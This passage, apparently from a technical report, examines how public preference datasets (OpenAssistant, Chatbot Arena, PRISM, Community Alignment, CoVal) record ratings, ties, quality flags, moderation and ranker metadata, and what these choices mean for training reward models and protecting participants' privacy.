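Ratings contain more information than pairwise choices, but converting them into pairs can misrepresent preferences because people use scales differently. If a generous ranker gives response A a 6 and a strict one gives response B a 5, the converted pair favours A, even if both would have chosen B with the two side by side. Scales are also coarse, which is why only the ranking separates the second and third monopsony answers.

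*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared absolute scores with pairwise choices. Paid crowdworkers judged how well a response to a worry about vaccines drew on an opinion the reader held. Some workers scored single responses from 1 to 5, and others chose between two responses or called them equal. Workers agreed on 57.3% of pairwise choices but only 44.2% of absolute scores, partly because scoring produced ties in 19.5% of pairs, compared with 8.5% for direct choices.

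After accounting for chance, agreement between workers was poor for both choices and scores, though about twice as good for choices. If workers had answered at random, with the same tie rates and the other answers evenly split, they would have agreed about 43% of the time on choices and 36% on scores. Their actual agreement was about 0.26 of the possible improvement over chance for choices and 0.13 for scores.

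Choosing better rankers helped at least as much as choosing a better format. For the second round, Stureborg and colleagues invited back only the most accurate 8% of workers, raised their pay from about $15–20 an hour to $25–30, and gave them regular feedback. Agreement on pairwise choices rose to 73.2%. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares pairwise choices and ratings under tighter control. In the study, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with the same people, pictures and criteria each time. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, pairwise choices reached 0.795 and ratings 0.697. The choices required 45,900 judgments against 3,750 ratings, but their advantage remained when the researchers equalized the numbers. Ratings, however, showed whether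 a painting was good or merely better than the one beside it. The researchers therefore took the order from the choices and used the ratings that experts agreed on to set the scale. Developers could do the same with an assistant's responses, though experts judging paintings are very different from visitors to a chat site.

High agreement does not prove that people are judging the right thing, since they may all be reacting to the same irrelevant feature. The answer format can also change the result. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses and found that the two disagreed in about 60% of comparisons. In 45% of the 500 human comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while in 14% the two formats gave opposite winners.

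Those reversals still make up a third of the cases in which both formats gave a winner. But they don't all come from the format, because people also disagreed within a single format. A fourth person's choice matched the verdict of the first three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit for near misses involving a tie. The paper's explanation is also unsettled. According to its summary, people rated dense responses higher but preferred accurate ones in direct comparison, yet in the example it discusses in detail, rankers favoured a dense response that raters had marked down.

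The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by pairwise choice, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings. These models were weak by today's standards, but a test in the same format as the training data may still make that data look better than it is.

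### Ties and "both bad"

Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before training on pairwise choices, reasoning that the usual loss cannot learn from them. In their human data, that would remove 31% of the answers. Dropping ties also makes the remaining preference look stronger than it was. Suppose that 36 of 100 rankers prefer response A, 24 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry gap between the scores is ln(36/24) = 0.41. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the gap is ln(56/44) = 0.24. The second figure better reflects the rankers' report that the responses were nearly equal.

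Ignoring ties may improve a leaderboard's ratings. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Arena votes in which 30% to 40% were ties. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for ties improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system, even though ties still had to be predicted. Skipping the updates for the same number of random votes did not help. The improvement is small (from 46.3% to 47.3% correct, for Bradley-Terry on votes about search), but it appeared in nearly every combination of dataset and rating system.

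One explanation for ties is that they depend more on the prompt than on the models. If a visitor asks for the capital of France, almost any two models will tie. In a sample of 3,000 votes, ties were 37% more likely for prompts that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely for those it rated least subjective. Ties were also almost as common between models with very different ratings as between models with similar ratings.

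That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which Zhao and colleagues used for the paintings, gives ties their own probability:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}$$

Here ν sets how common ties are. Under the formula, ties are most likely between equal models, but the probability falls slowly as the rating gap grows. With ν = 1, equal models tie 33% of the time. Two models 200 rating points apart, where the stronger wins about three-quarters of the votes that aren't ties, still tie 30% of the time. Tang and colleagues found a drop of about that size for the widest gaps. Their votes therefore also fit the traditional reading of ties, which makes the prediction test a better argument than the tie rates.

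Unlike the leaderboard, a reward model scores responses, not models. Two correct answers about the capital of France are equally good, so a tie is the right label for them. A developer who drops tied votes, as the leaderboard does, loses correct information.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a "both bad" vote because it has no outcome in which both responses lose. Developers have to drop these votes, treat them as ties or invent another code. Stanford AIMS Lab codes them as zero, the same as a loss, so anyone who reads every zero as a win for the other model will count responses that visitors rejected as wins. Treating the votes as ties is safer, but it records two bad responses the same way as two excellent ones. To preserve the fact that visitors rejected both responses, a developer needs a separate label on each one.

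### Votes that depend on earlier votes

Since a redesign in May 2025, an Arena visitor who keeps chatting after a vote gets two new models. LMArena gives both models the winning response as context, so each may have to build on another model's answer. LMArena calls a vote's position in the conversation's sequence of votes its evaluation order. About 70% of the votes in its 2025 release come first in their sequence, and the longest sequence has 118 votes.

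LMArena compared scores from first votes alone with scores from all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. These models are old now, but the effect comes from the site's design and could change the scores of newer ones.

One explanation is that models do better when they continue text in their own style. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from first to second votes was much smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was smaller still. The same test gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. The test also has a weakness, because a visitor who has just voted for a Gemini response has shown that they like Gemini's style or has asked the kind of question it handles well, and either would help the next Gemini model whatever the context. Assigning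 the context at random would separate these explanations.

After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each of the two new models receives the previous response from its own side of the screen, so one may continue from a good answer and the other from a poor one. This adds noise to a leaderboard, and it means the two new responses don't form a valid preference pair for training, which requires two responses to the same prompt. The derivation of DPO also relies on a shared prompt, because the term that depends on the prompt cancels only if the prompt is the same for both responses.

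A developer can find these cases because the release records each vote's position in its session and includes the earlier rounds. But the two fields that contain the models' conversations cover only the current round, so someone who trains on those fields alone will see two answers to the same question but not the different earlier rounds that led to them.

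## Quality flags attached to prompts and responses

The top-ranked response to a prompt may still be abusive, in the wrong language or off topic, so OpenAssistant asked volunteers to label each message individually before anyone ranked it. The dataset's quality flags consist of these labels, moderators' decisions and scores from an automatic classifier. Developers use the flags to decide what to train on.

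### The flags on one message

OpenAssistant documents its format with a sample message, a story that begins "It was the winter of 2035, and artificial intelligence". Three volunteers labelled it, with these results:

| Field in the data | Question for the volunteer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| spam | Is the text unrelated to what came before? | 0 |
| lang_mismatch | Is it in a different language from the intended one? | 0 |
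| pii | Does it contain private information that could identify someone? | 0 |
| not_appropriate | If it is a prompt, does it lack a clear request? | 0 |
| hate_speech | Does it express prejudice against a legally protected group? | 0 |
| sexual_content | Does it contain or request sexually explicit content? | 0 |
| quality | How well does it follow the guidelines? | 0.416 |
| creativity | How unusual or original is it? | 0.33 |
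| humor | How humorous is it? | 0 |
| toxicity | How rude is it? | 0.16 |
| violence | How violent is it? | 0.16 |

The first six questions take a yes or no, and the value is the share of volunteers who answered yes. The other five use a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the project averages the answers. Many replies have two more labels, helpfulness and fails_task. A reply fails the task if it ignores the request or contains incorrect information, so the label doesn't distinguish an irrelevant reply from an otherwise good one with a wrong date.

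The story also has a review count of 3, a positive review result and a "deleted" field set to false. Its "synthetic" field is true because an early OpenAssistant model wrote the story. Its rank is 0, the top rank, even though its quality is below the middle of the scale, presumably because the other responses to the same prompt were worse. A preference pair made from this story would present a mediocre text as the preferred one, and a developer would notice only by checking the quality label.

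Some field names are misleading. The toxicity label, for example, records rudeness, on a scale labelled "Rude/Polite" in the guidelines. The data also contain a second toxicity value, from Detoxify, a program that scores text for offensive content. The two values can differ widely. When a volunteer responded to the first monopsony answer with "Now explain it to a dog", labellers put the rudeness at 0.5, while Detoxify scored it 0.04.

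The guidelines define "not_appropriate" only for prompts, as the lack of a clear request, although the name suggests offensive text. Köpf and colleagues nevertheless group it with hate speech and sexual content when they compare volunteers' toxicity labels with Detoxify's scores on 115,153 messages. They found that each human label correlated with at least one Detoxify category, and each category with at least one label, which they take as a sign of agreement. But their comparison would count a volunteer who followed the definition and applied the label to a vague prompt as having reported toxicity.

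The label "spam" means unrelated text, but the OpenAssistant code documentation uses the word for any message that failed review. The project's file of spam messages also includes deleted ones. Wrong language tags are a frequent reason for deletion, so a good Catalan answer that its author filed under Spanish could end up in the spam file.

### What the averages hide

For a yes-or-no label, the stored share and the number of answers are enough to work out how many volunteers said yes. A spam value of 0.33 from three volunteers means that one of them called the message spam. Averaging the five-point scales loses more. The story's quality of 0.416 is 1.25 divided by 3, and four different sets of ratings add up to 1.25:

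| Three ratings | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.25, 1 | 1 |

In the first case, three people roughly agree that the story is a little below average. In the last, one person gave it the best possible rating and another gave it the worst. A developer might want to drop the story in the first case and send it to more reviewers in the last, but can't tell from the data which case applies.

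Three ratings on a five-point scale can combine in 35 ways, ignoring order, but they produce only 13 different averages. Averages near the middle reveal the least about the individual ratings, since an average near either end is possible only when people largely agree. The first monopsony answer's 0.92 can only come from two ratings of 1 and one of 0.75. The second answer's 0.83 comes from either 1, 1 and 0.5 or 1, 0.75 and 0.75. The two averages therefore differ by the equivalent of one person changing a rating by one step, which is too little to confirm that volunteers ranked the answers correctly.

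The project counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions separately, so they show disagreement that an average can hide. A Spanish prompt about Piaget's stages of child development has an average quality of 0.625, but it received nine of each reaction, and volunteers skipped the task of answering it 14 times.

The number of answers also varies from label to label. Under the published settings, volunteers had to answer the full set of questions when reviewing an opening prompt or an assistant's reply. For user follow-ups, they were given the full set only 10% of the time and otherwise just the mandatory labels. A follow-up with three reviews may therefore have a quality value from only one person, so developers need to check the count that comes with each label.

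### How a message passes review

A message needed three reviews and an acceptance score of 0.6. Köpf and colleagues don't explain how the site calculated the score, but the released messages are mostly consistent with it being the share of reviewers who did not call the message spam. If so, two of three reviewers would have to accept the message, and any threshold between 0.34 and 0.66 would have the same effect.

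One reply in the monopsony conversation shows how lenient this was. A volunteer had asked how regulators could stop employers from abusing a monopsony. The reply, one of three, begins "Yes, that's correct" and then discusses whether to keep two pieces of program code in the same file. Its fails_task value is 1, meaning that everyone who answered that question thought it failed. It also fits the definition of spam exactly, but only one reviewer in three called it spam, so it passed. Volunteers then ranked it last, which produced two preference pairs that a reward model can get right just by detecting that one response is off topic.

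Another reply in the same conversation concerns the descendants of a painter who died in 1905. Half of its labellers called it spam, but it also passed. With four reviews, its score under the simple rule would be 0.5, which is too low to pass. The site may have decided after the third review, or the settings may have been looser in February 2023.

If this reading of the score is right, factual errors didn't stop a message from passing. Labellers recorded what they found about a reply's accuracy in the quality and fails_task labels, which apparently didn't affect whether it passed. Users of the data can still apply a stricter standard, for example by dropping every reply that most labellers thought had failed the task.

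The site also deleted any reply that received more than four red flags, and it stopped a whole tree if the opening prompt received that many. The project stored red flags with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, so filtering on the labels alone will miss them. The field list in Undi95's *oasst2 toxic*, an extract from the second release, confirms where the flags are stored.

Messages that many people see are more likely to reach a fixed number of flags. Anyone who works on a later part of a conversation also sees its opening prompt. A reply at the end of a tree may have only six readers, its three reviewers and three rankers, and five of them would have to flag it to reach a threshold of five.

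Human moderators reviewed messages that volunteers had labelled for hate speech, personal information or other violations, and could delete a single message or everything a user had written. The data record each deletion but not the reason, so readers can't tell a message deleted for a wrong language tag from one deleted for a threat.

Some deleted messages reached the training data, although they were not supposed to. In *Where is the missing data?*, a discussion that avacaondata opened on the dataset's page, another user reported that finished trees still contained deleted messages and messages without a positive review result. A maintainer explained that a blank result means the message never got enough reviews, and another maintainer advised ignoring both kinds of message. Anyone who loads the finished trees without checking the flags may train on messages the project had not accepted.

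The maintainer also suggested that developers could use the rejected messages as extra bad examples when training a reward model. This would work for spam and abuse, but including good answers with the wrong language tag would train the reward model to give good answers low scores. The data don't include reasons for deletion, so developers would have to find these answers by running a language detector or reading the messages.

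### Why one deletion removes several messages

When moderators delete a message, every message below it in the tree must also be deleted, even if nothing is wrong with it, because a reply depends on the conversation before it. If a moderator deleted one of the answers about dividing by zero but kept the follow-up "Math is confusing", the follow-up would have nothing to respond to, and an assistant trained on what remained would learn to continue a conversation with a missing message.

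In a full tree of nine messages, deleting one of the two answers to the opening prompt also removes the follow-up to that answer and the two replies to the follow-up, leaving five messages. The tree loses two of its three preference pairs, because the two deleted replies formed one pair and the remaining answer to the opening prompt has nothing to be ranked against. Of the 45 tasks volunteers completed for the tree, 22 are wasted (four writing tasks, twelve reviews and six rankings).

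Deleting a reply at the end of the tree removes only that reply and one pair. Early review therefore saves work, because rejecting a message before anyone has replied to it removes nothing else. Deletions remove more when moderators make them later, after finding that a user has contributed pasted or abusive material to many conversations.

The rule also makes "deleted" a poor label for research on quality, because the field has the same value for messages that broke a rule and for acceptable replies in the wrong place.

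### How well moderation removed offensive text

Köpf and colleagues used Detoxify to check the moderators' work. They took 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, leaving out unfinished trees, and compared the 3,422 messages that reviewers or moderators had removed with the 71,359 that stayed:

| Average Detoxify score | Deleted | Retained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.6% | 1.0% | 4.7 |
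| Sexually explicit | 1.4% | 0.2% | 7.9 |
| Attack on an identity | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5.4 |
| Threat | 0.4% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| Obscenity | 2.0% | 0.6% | 3.4 |
| Insult | 2.1% | 0.7% | 2.9 |

"OpenAssistant Conversations" concludes that moderation was effective because Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, gave deleted messages a higher average toxicity score (4.625%) than retained ones (0.988%). This is good evidence that offensive messages were more likely than others to be deleted, but it doesn't show how many stayed, which is what a developer most needs to know. If the scores were accurate probabilities, about 158 of the 3,422 deleted messages and 705 of the 71,359 retained messages would be toxic, so moderation would have caught fewer than one in five toxic messages.

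This estimate is probably too harsh, because Detoxify also flags harmless text. Judging by its file name, Undi95's extract contains English messages with a toxicity score above 0.5. Much of it is real abuse, but it also includes "Why does my code suck?" and a recommendation for a beginner's tutorial with three balls. If most of the 705 are false alarms like these, the moderators did much better than one in five. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the retained messages.

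The low average for deleted messages also suggests that most deletions had little to do with toxicity. Köpf and colleagues mention inaccuracy and poor grammar as possible reasons, and conclude that a program like Detoxify can't decide on its own which messages are unsuitable. The comparison can't show whether the moderators removed false statements, because Detoxify doesn't check facts.

### Replies pasted from ChatGPT

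OpenAssistant began collecting messages less than two months after ChatGPT was released, and contributors could easily earn points by pasting in ChatGPT's answers. To find these answers, the project searched for the phrases "knowledge cutoff after September 2021" and "as a large language model".

A phrase filter catches only careless copying, since deleting one sentence is enough to get past it. This filter could also have removed honest work. Under the guidelines, volunteers answering questions on risky subjects such as medicine or law were supposed to warn the user that "as a language model" the assistant could be wrong, so a volunteer who followed them might easily have written the filtered phrase.

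LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply* asked labellers to penalize text that came from a chatbot. It allowed them to use detectors such as ZeroGPT, but warned that these can miss chatbot text and flag human writing. Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many human-written replies. Suppose volunteers pasted 100 of 1,000 replies from a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 80 pasted replies and 45 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged replies would be human-written.

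The instruction also makes the quality ratings harder to interpret. A low rating may mean that the answer was poor, or that it was good enough that a labeller suspected an AI wrote it. There is no label for suspected AI text to distinguish the two cases.

The "synthetic" field doesn't reveal answers that volunteers pasted from ChatGPT, because it marks only text that the project knew a model had written. In the default download of the first release, the field is false for every message, including any pasted answers that remain. If rankers often preferred those fluent answers to volunteers' hurried ones, a reward model trained on the data learned to favour ChatGPT's style from texts that its developers believed people had written.

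Arena avoids this problem for responses, since models write all of them and each record includes the model's name. A visitor can still paste in a prompt that a chatbot wrote, and the record won't show where it came from.

### Arena's automatic category tags

Arena has too many conversations for volunteers to label, so a language model assigns the tags. LMArena tags prompts as mathematics, creative writing, instruction following or "hard", and marks conversations that involve code. These tags describe the kind of prompt more than its quality, but developers can use them in the same way. For example, they can train only on hard prompts, which make up about a third of the total.

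LMArena compared votes from before and after its site's redesign in May 2025. The shares tagged as hard prompts and coding had risen, while the shares tagged as mathematics, creative writing and instruction following had fallen. Most of the drop in instruction following occurred because LMArena had replaced the model that assigned the tags, Meta's Llama 3 70B, with DeepSeek V3.

The new classifier had much higher precision and lower recall, meaning that more of the prompts it tagged belonged in the category, but it also missed more of those that did. A change like this can have a large effect on its own. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 prompts really are about following instructions. A classifier with 90% recall and 60% precision finds 270 of them and wrongly tags another 180, for a total of 450. One with 60% recall and 90% precision finds 180 and wrongly tags 20, for a total of 200. The category's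 share falls from 45% to 20%, although the prompts are the same. (These numbers are invented.)

LMArena measured the classifiers' precision and recall against labels from four large models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4.5). It counted a prompt as belonging to a category if at least two of the four models labeled it that way, so an even split counted as a yes. This is a practical way to choose a classifier, but it tests agreement with other language models, one of which comes from the same company as the winning classifier. If all four models misapplied the "instruction following" category in the same way, their shared errors would count as correct.

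LMArena cites the change of classifier only to explain the shift in instruction following. But the same model also assigns the other categories, so some of the apparent rise in hard prompts may come from the switch. The redesign may also have attracted different visitors or changed what they asked, and the published shares do not separate these causes.

OpenAssistant's labels can drift too, since the project changed its settings during collection and different volunteers labelled different messages. Nobody can now ask the same volunteers to relabel everything, but Arena's tags are easier to repair because the 2025 release contains the full conversations. A developer can run one classifier over all of them to get tags that are comparable across all months, though the tags will still contain that classifier's mistakes.

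## What is recorded about the ranker and the vote

A developer needs metadata about rankers to tell whether, for example, one visitor cast a tenth of the votes in a preference dataset. Labels on messages can't show this because they describe only the text. Public datasets differ greatly in how much ranker metadata they contain.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records the most about each person. Its 1,500 participants filled in a survey about themselves before rating any responses. Chatbot Arena's visitors answer no such questions. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (LMSYS, 2023) covers 33,000 conversations from more than 13,000 visitors and distinguishes the visitors only by an anonymous code.

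| Release | Ranker identifier | Rankings | Demographics | Session | Time | Language | Reason given | Rankers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | No | Merged | No | No | Of the message only | Yes | No | Number not released |
| Arena, 2023 | Yes | Individual | No | Not listed | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Arena, July 2025 | Not listed | Individual | No | Yes, with vote order | Not listed | Not listed | No | 1 |
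| PRISM | Yes | Individual | Yes | By conversation | Within one month | Yes | Per conversation | 1 |
| Community Alignment | Yes | Individual | Yes | By conversation | Two collection waves | Yes | For 44% of comparisons | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| CoVal | Yes | Individual | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | For every ranking | About 17 |

"Not listed" means the publisher's list of fields omits the item. LMArena lists only what it considers the key fields, so its files may contain others.

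### Whose identifier OpenAssistant stores

The "user_id" field in OpenAssistant's files belongs to the message, though it is easy to mistake for a ranker's identifier. Even the sample story about the winter of 2035, which a model wrote, has a "user_id". The field can help answer questions about writers, such as whether a few prolific volunteers wrote most of the top-ranked replies, but it doesn't identify who ranked those replies highest.

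The project's plans for training data also left out the rankers. In LAION's *Data Schemas*, a ranking record contains a conversation and the candidate responses "in order of decreasing preference", with no field for the person who chose that order. The same document mentions a database for the crowdsourced data, which must have held the individual rankings before the project merged them. None of the export files that OpenAssistant describes (finished trees, all trees, spam and prompts) contains those individual rankings.

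The date has the same limitation. It shows when someone wrote a message, so an outsider can't tell whether volunteers ranked it the next day or a month later.

### Questions that depend on each field

Ranker identifiers let a developer see when many votes come from one person and limit how much each person contributes. For example, 900 visitors might each cast one vote between a short response and a long one, and split evenly, while another visitor votes 100 times and always picks the long one. Long responses would then win 55% of the 1,000 votes, which without identifiers looks like a mild preference shared by many people. Participation was uneven in Community Alignment, where the median ranker completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

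Identifiers also affect how certain an estimate is. A person's choices tend to resemble one another, so 65 comparisons from one person reveal less about a population than single comparisons from 65 people. Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of comparisons, *m* is the average number per person, and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same person. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, or about 65 each. If ρ were 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, the comparisons would carry about as much information as 56,000 independent ones. Without identifiers linking comparisons to people, nobody can estimate ρ, and a developer who ignores it will be too confident in the results.

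To measure a person's consistency, researchers need an identifier for that person and enough of their votes. LMSYS's 2023 release averages only about 2.5 conversations per visitor. Zhang and colleagues report medians of 19 comparisons per person for PRISM and 67 for Community Alignment. These are more promising, but most of the comparisons concern different prompts, so a change in someone's choices may just reflect a change of subject. The cleanest test would be to show people the same responses again later.

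Arena's July 2025 release groups votes into sessions, and LMArena assumes that each session generally comes from one person. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, so a session averages about 1.4 votes. The session code doesn't connect a visitor's separate visits, so someone who starts 100 sessions looks like 100 people unless the files contain an identifier that LMArena doesn't list. This release is therefore better than the older one for studying follow-up questions, but worse for finding visitors with too much influence.

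Demographic fields let researchers compare groups, but the comparison is much easier to interpret if both groups judged the same responses to the same prompt. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so two groups may rate a model differently because they asked it about different subjects. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for prompts with nearly the same meaning. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Community Alignment and CoVal avoid the problem by showing many people the same prompt and responses.

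Researchers need dates to study drift, a change in preferences over time. PRISM can't show much drift because Kirk and colleagues collected all of it between 22 November and 22 December 2023, when Christmas and the Israel–Palestine conflict were on participants' minds. Community Alignment has one wave from April and May 2025 and another from September and October. Simply comparing the two would be misleading, since Zhang and colleagues aimed the second wave at groups that were scarce in the first. A developer would have to compare similar people across the waves to tell whether opinions had changed or only the mix of participants.

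A language field usually records the language of the conversation, which is only a rough guide to the languages the ranker speaks. Community Alignment's rankers in France, Italy and Brazil were native speakers of the language they worked in, but also had to know some English because the instructions were in English. Their choices may not represent people in those countries who speak no English.

### What written reasons add

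In one CoVal prompt, the question is whether people should stop eating beef. Response A weighs health, the environment, ethics and culture. B defends personal choice, C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and D argues that people should definitely stop. Of 14 participants, seven put A first, five put B first, one put C first and one tied A with B.

Four people ranked the responses B, A, C, D. One liked B's emphasis on personal freedom, and another liked that it answered the question directly. A reward model trained on the rankings would treat these votes as identical, but the two people might want opposite things on another prompt, such as one where the direct answer is that the user has no choice.

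Reasons can also reveal doubtful votes. One participant objected to responses that push people to give up food they love, but ranked D, the only response that does so, above the balanced A. This person may have misread the responses or mixed up the letters. Without the stated reason, the ranking would have looked like an unusual but sincere opinion.

CoVal also records the standard used for each ranking. Participants ranked the responses twice, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. One person put response C first in the personal ranking and last in the other. Arena visitors could use either standard, and their votes would not show which.

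PRISM asked participants for reasons after each conversation, and they wrote 29 words on average about the whole exchange. They also rated how well their favourite model had done on qualities such as factuality and fluency, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Kirk and colleagues found that these two sets of ratings were strongly correlated, but that both were only weakly related to what the same people had called important in the survey. They suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this gap. The gap suggests that a general statement of values is a poor substitute for a reason given at the time of the vote. One possible explanation for the strong correlation is that people asked why they chose a response simply report what was good about it.

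Community Alignment includes rankers' reasons for individual comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues used to check the rankers' work. Auditors graded samples of these explanations, and the project removed rankers who repeatedly wrote poor ones. This encourages rankers to pay attention, but it could also influence their choices. Everyone had to write in English so that the auditors could read the explanations, and a ranker writing in a second language may pick the response that is easiest to defend. CoVal let people write in their native language, so its explanations may be more natural, but users of the data have to translate some of them.

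OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how researchers used the participants' written reasons from CoVal to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one method, a researcher read the participants' feedback and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether the reasons supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. In another, a model also drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI never showed the final proposals to the participants, so it doesn't know whether it understood their views correctly.

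### How CoVal turns reasons into scores

Free-text reasons are hard to aggregate, so CoVal also collected reasons in a more structured form. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a response should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should not, and its size showed how strongly the participant felt. For a prompt about universal basic income, participants favoured citing evidence from real trials and opposed hinting that poorer people are lazy.

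Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, Hitzig and colleagues had around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The whole task took a median of about 22 minutes per prompt, far longer than a vote on Arena takes.

To score a response, they add up the contributions of all the criteria it meets and divide by the highest possible total. Each criterion contributes

$$\bar{w}\,n^{1/4}$$

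where *w̄* is its average rating and *n* is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10, even though nobody else saw it. One person's idea can thus count nearly as much as one that 16 people considered. Simply adding up the ratings would give 96 against 10, which would protect the score from odd individual criteria but bury good ideas that only one person had.

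A shorter version, CoVal-core, does not use this formula. It keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and a response's score is the share of these criteria it meets. As a result, minority views mostly disappear.

### Testing the scores on new rankings

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts and 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants from 31 countries. They ranked three responses to each prompt: the crowd's original favourite, a version of it that a model had rewritten to meet up to three more criteria, and a version that the model had rewritten the same number of times only to make it clearer and more helpful.

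The criteria matched individual choices a little over 60% of the time for both returning and new participants, so the criteria don't just reflect the tastes of the people who wrote them. The full set of criteria matched the crowd's order on 75% of pairs, and the core set matched it on 76%.

The second result is higher because it counts something easier to predict. Suppose ten people compare two responses and seven prefer the first. A score that favours the first is right about seven of the ten individual choices, and no score can do better. But the crowd's order contains only one verdict on this pair, so the same score is completely right about the crowd. (Hitzig and colleagues produce that order by averaging the positions people gave each response.)

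Both results can describe the same scores. If the scores agree with the crowd on three-quarters of pairs, where 70% of people are in the majority, and disagree on the rest, where the majority is only 60%, they predict 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 62.5% of individual choices. A figure like this is also better than it sounds. When people split 70 to 30, two people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time, while a score that always matches the majority predicts 70% of individual choices.

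A stronger reason to be cautious about the 75% is that, on the four original responses, the scores matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs with the full criteria and 58% with the core criteria, even though people could see those responses when they rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues found that choices became more predictable as the gap in scores grew, so the wider range of scores among the original responses should have made their order easier to predict. They warn that the two studies are hard to compare because the responses differed.

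That difference may itself explain the better result. If people generally preferred the rewritten versions to the original, any score that rewards added detail would have done well. The comparison between the two rewritten versions is the best test of the criteria, but the reported averages combine it with the other two pairs.

Readers can dispute the parts of even a rough score, which they can't do with a bare vote. Hitzig and colleagues scored two versions of GPT-5 on a request from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 Chat met two of the four core criteria and GPT-5 Thinking met all four. One criterion was to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. If a reader thinks this is none of the assistant's business and removes it, the scores become two out of three and three out of three, and GPT-5 Thinking still ranks higher.

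### Privacy, consent and withdrawal

The fields that make a dataset useful also make people easier to recognise. CoVal has eight participants from Switzerland. If their recorded gender, age group and education could combine in 40 equally likely ways, each person would have an 84% chance of being the only one of the eight with their combination. The true figure would be lower because real combinations are less evenly spread. But PRISM also records religion, ethnicity, marital status, employment and country of birth, which make unique combinations more likely.

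To identify a person from a unique record, someone would also need to know that the person took part, or have another list to match the record against. A colleague or relative might know enough. They could then use the ranker identifier to find everything else that person wrote in the dataset, which in PRISM can include opinions on abortion, religion and war. Researchers need this same link between records to measure consistency and influence, so a publisher can't remove the risk without losing some of the link's benefits.

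Prompts can also reveal who wrote them. Zhang and colleagues told rankers not to enter names, addresses or other personal details, but asked them to talk about something important to them, such as work, religion or family. An answer could easily mention an unusual job and a family illness. LMSYS tried to remove every conversation containing personal information before its 2023 release. Kirk and colleagues checked PRISM's texts for personal information, replaced participants' platform identities with codes and prohibited users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but acknowledged that some risk remains.

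Publishers differ in how much personal information they release. PRISM includes participants' short descriptions of their values and beliefs. CoVal's participants also described themselves, but OpenAI withheld those texts and released ages only in broad groups. That seems sensible because free text about oneself is risky to publish, and the structured fields already allow most comparisons between groups. For a site like Arena, a reasonable compromise would be to give each visitor a new random code in every release. Researchers could still detect heavy voters within a release but couldn't follow a person for years.

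PRISM's participants gave informed consent, using a form that told them about the plans to publish. OpenAssistant released its data under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists Arena's 2025 data under CC BY 4.0, which CoVal also uses. Both licences let anyone copy and share the data. If a ranker later withdraws consent, the publisher can delete the records from its own copy, but it can't recall other copies or undo the training of a model.

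A publisher needs identifiers to find the records of someone who wants to withdraw. A developer with a copy of OpenAssistant's data couldn't remove one volunteer's rankings even if that volunteer asked, because the data includes them only as part of merged ranks.

### How well datasets document their rankers

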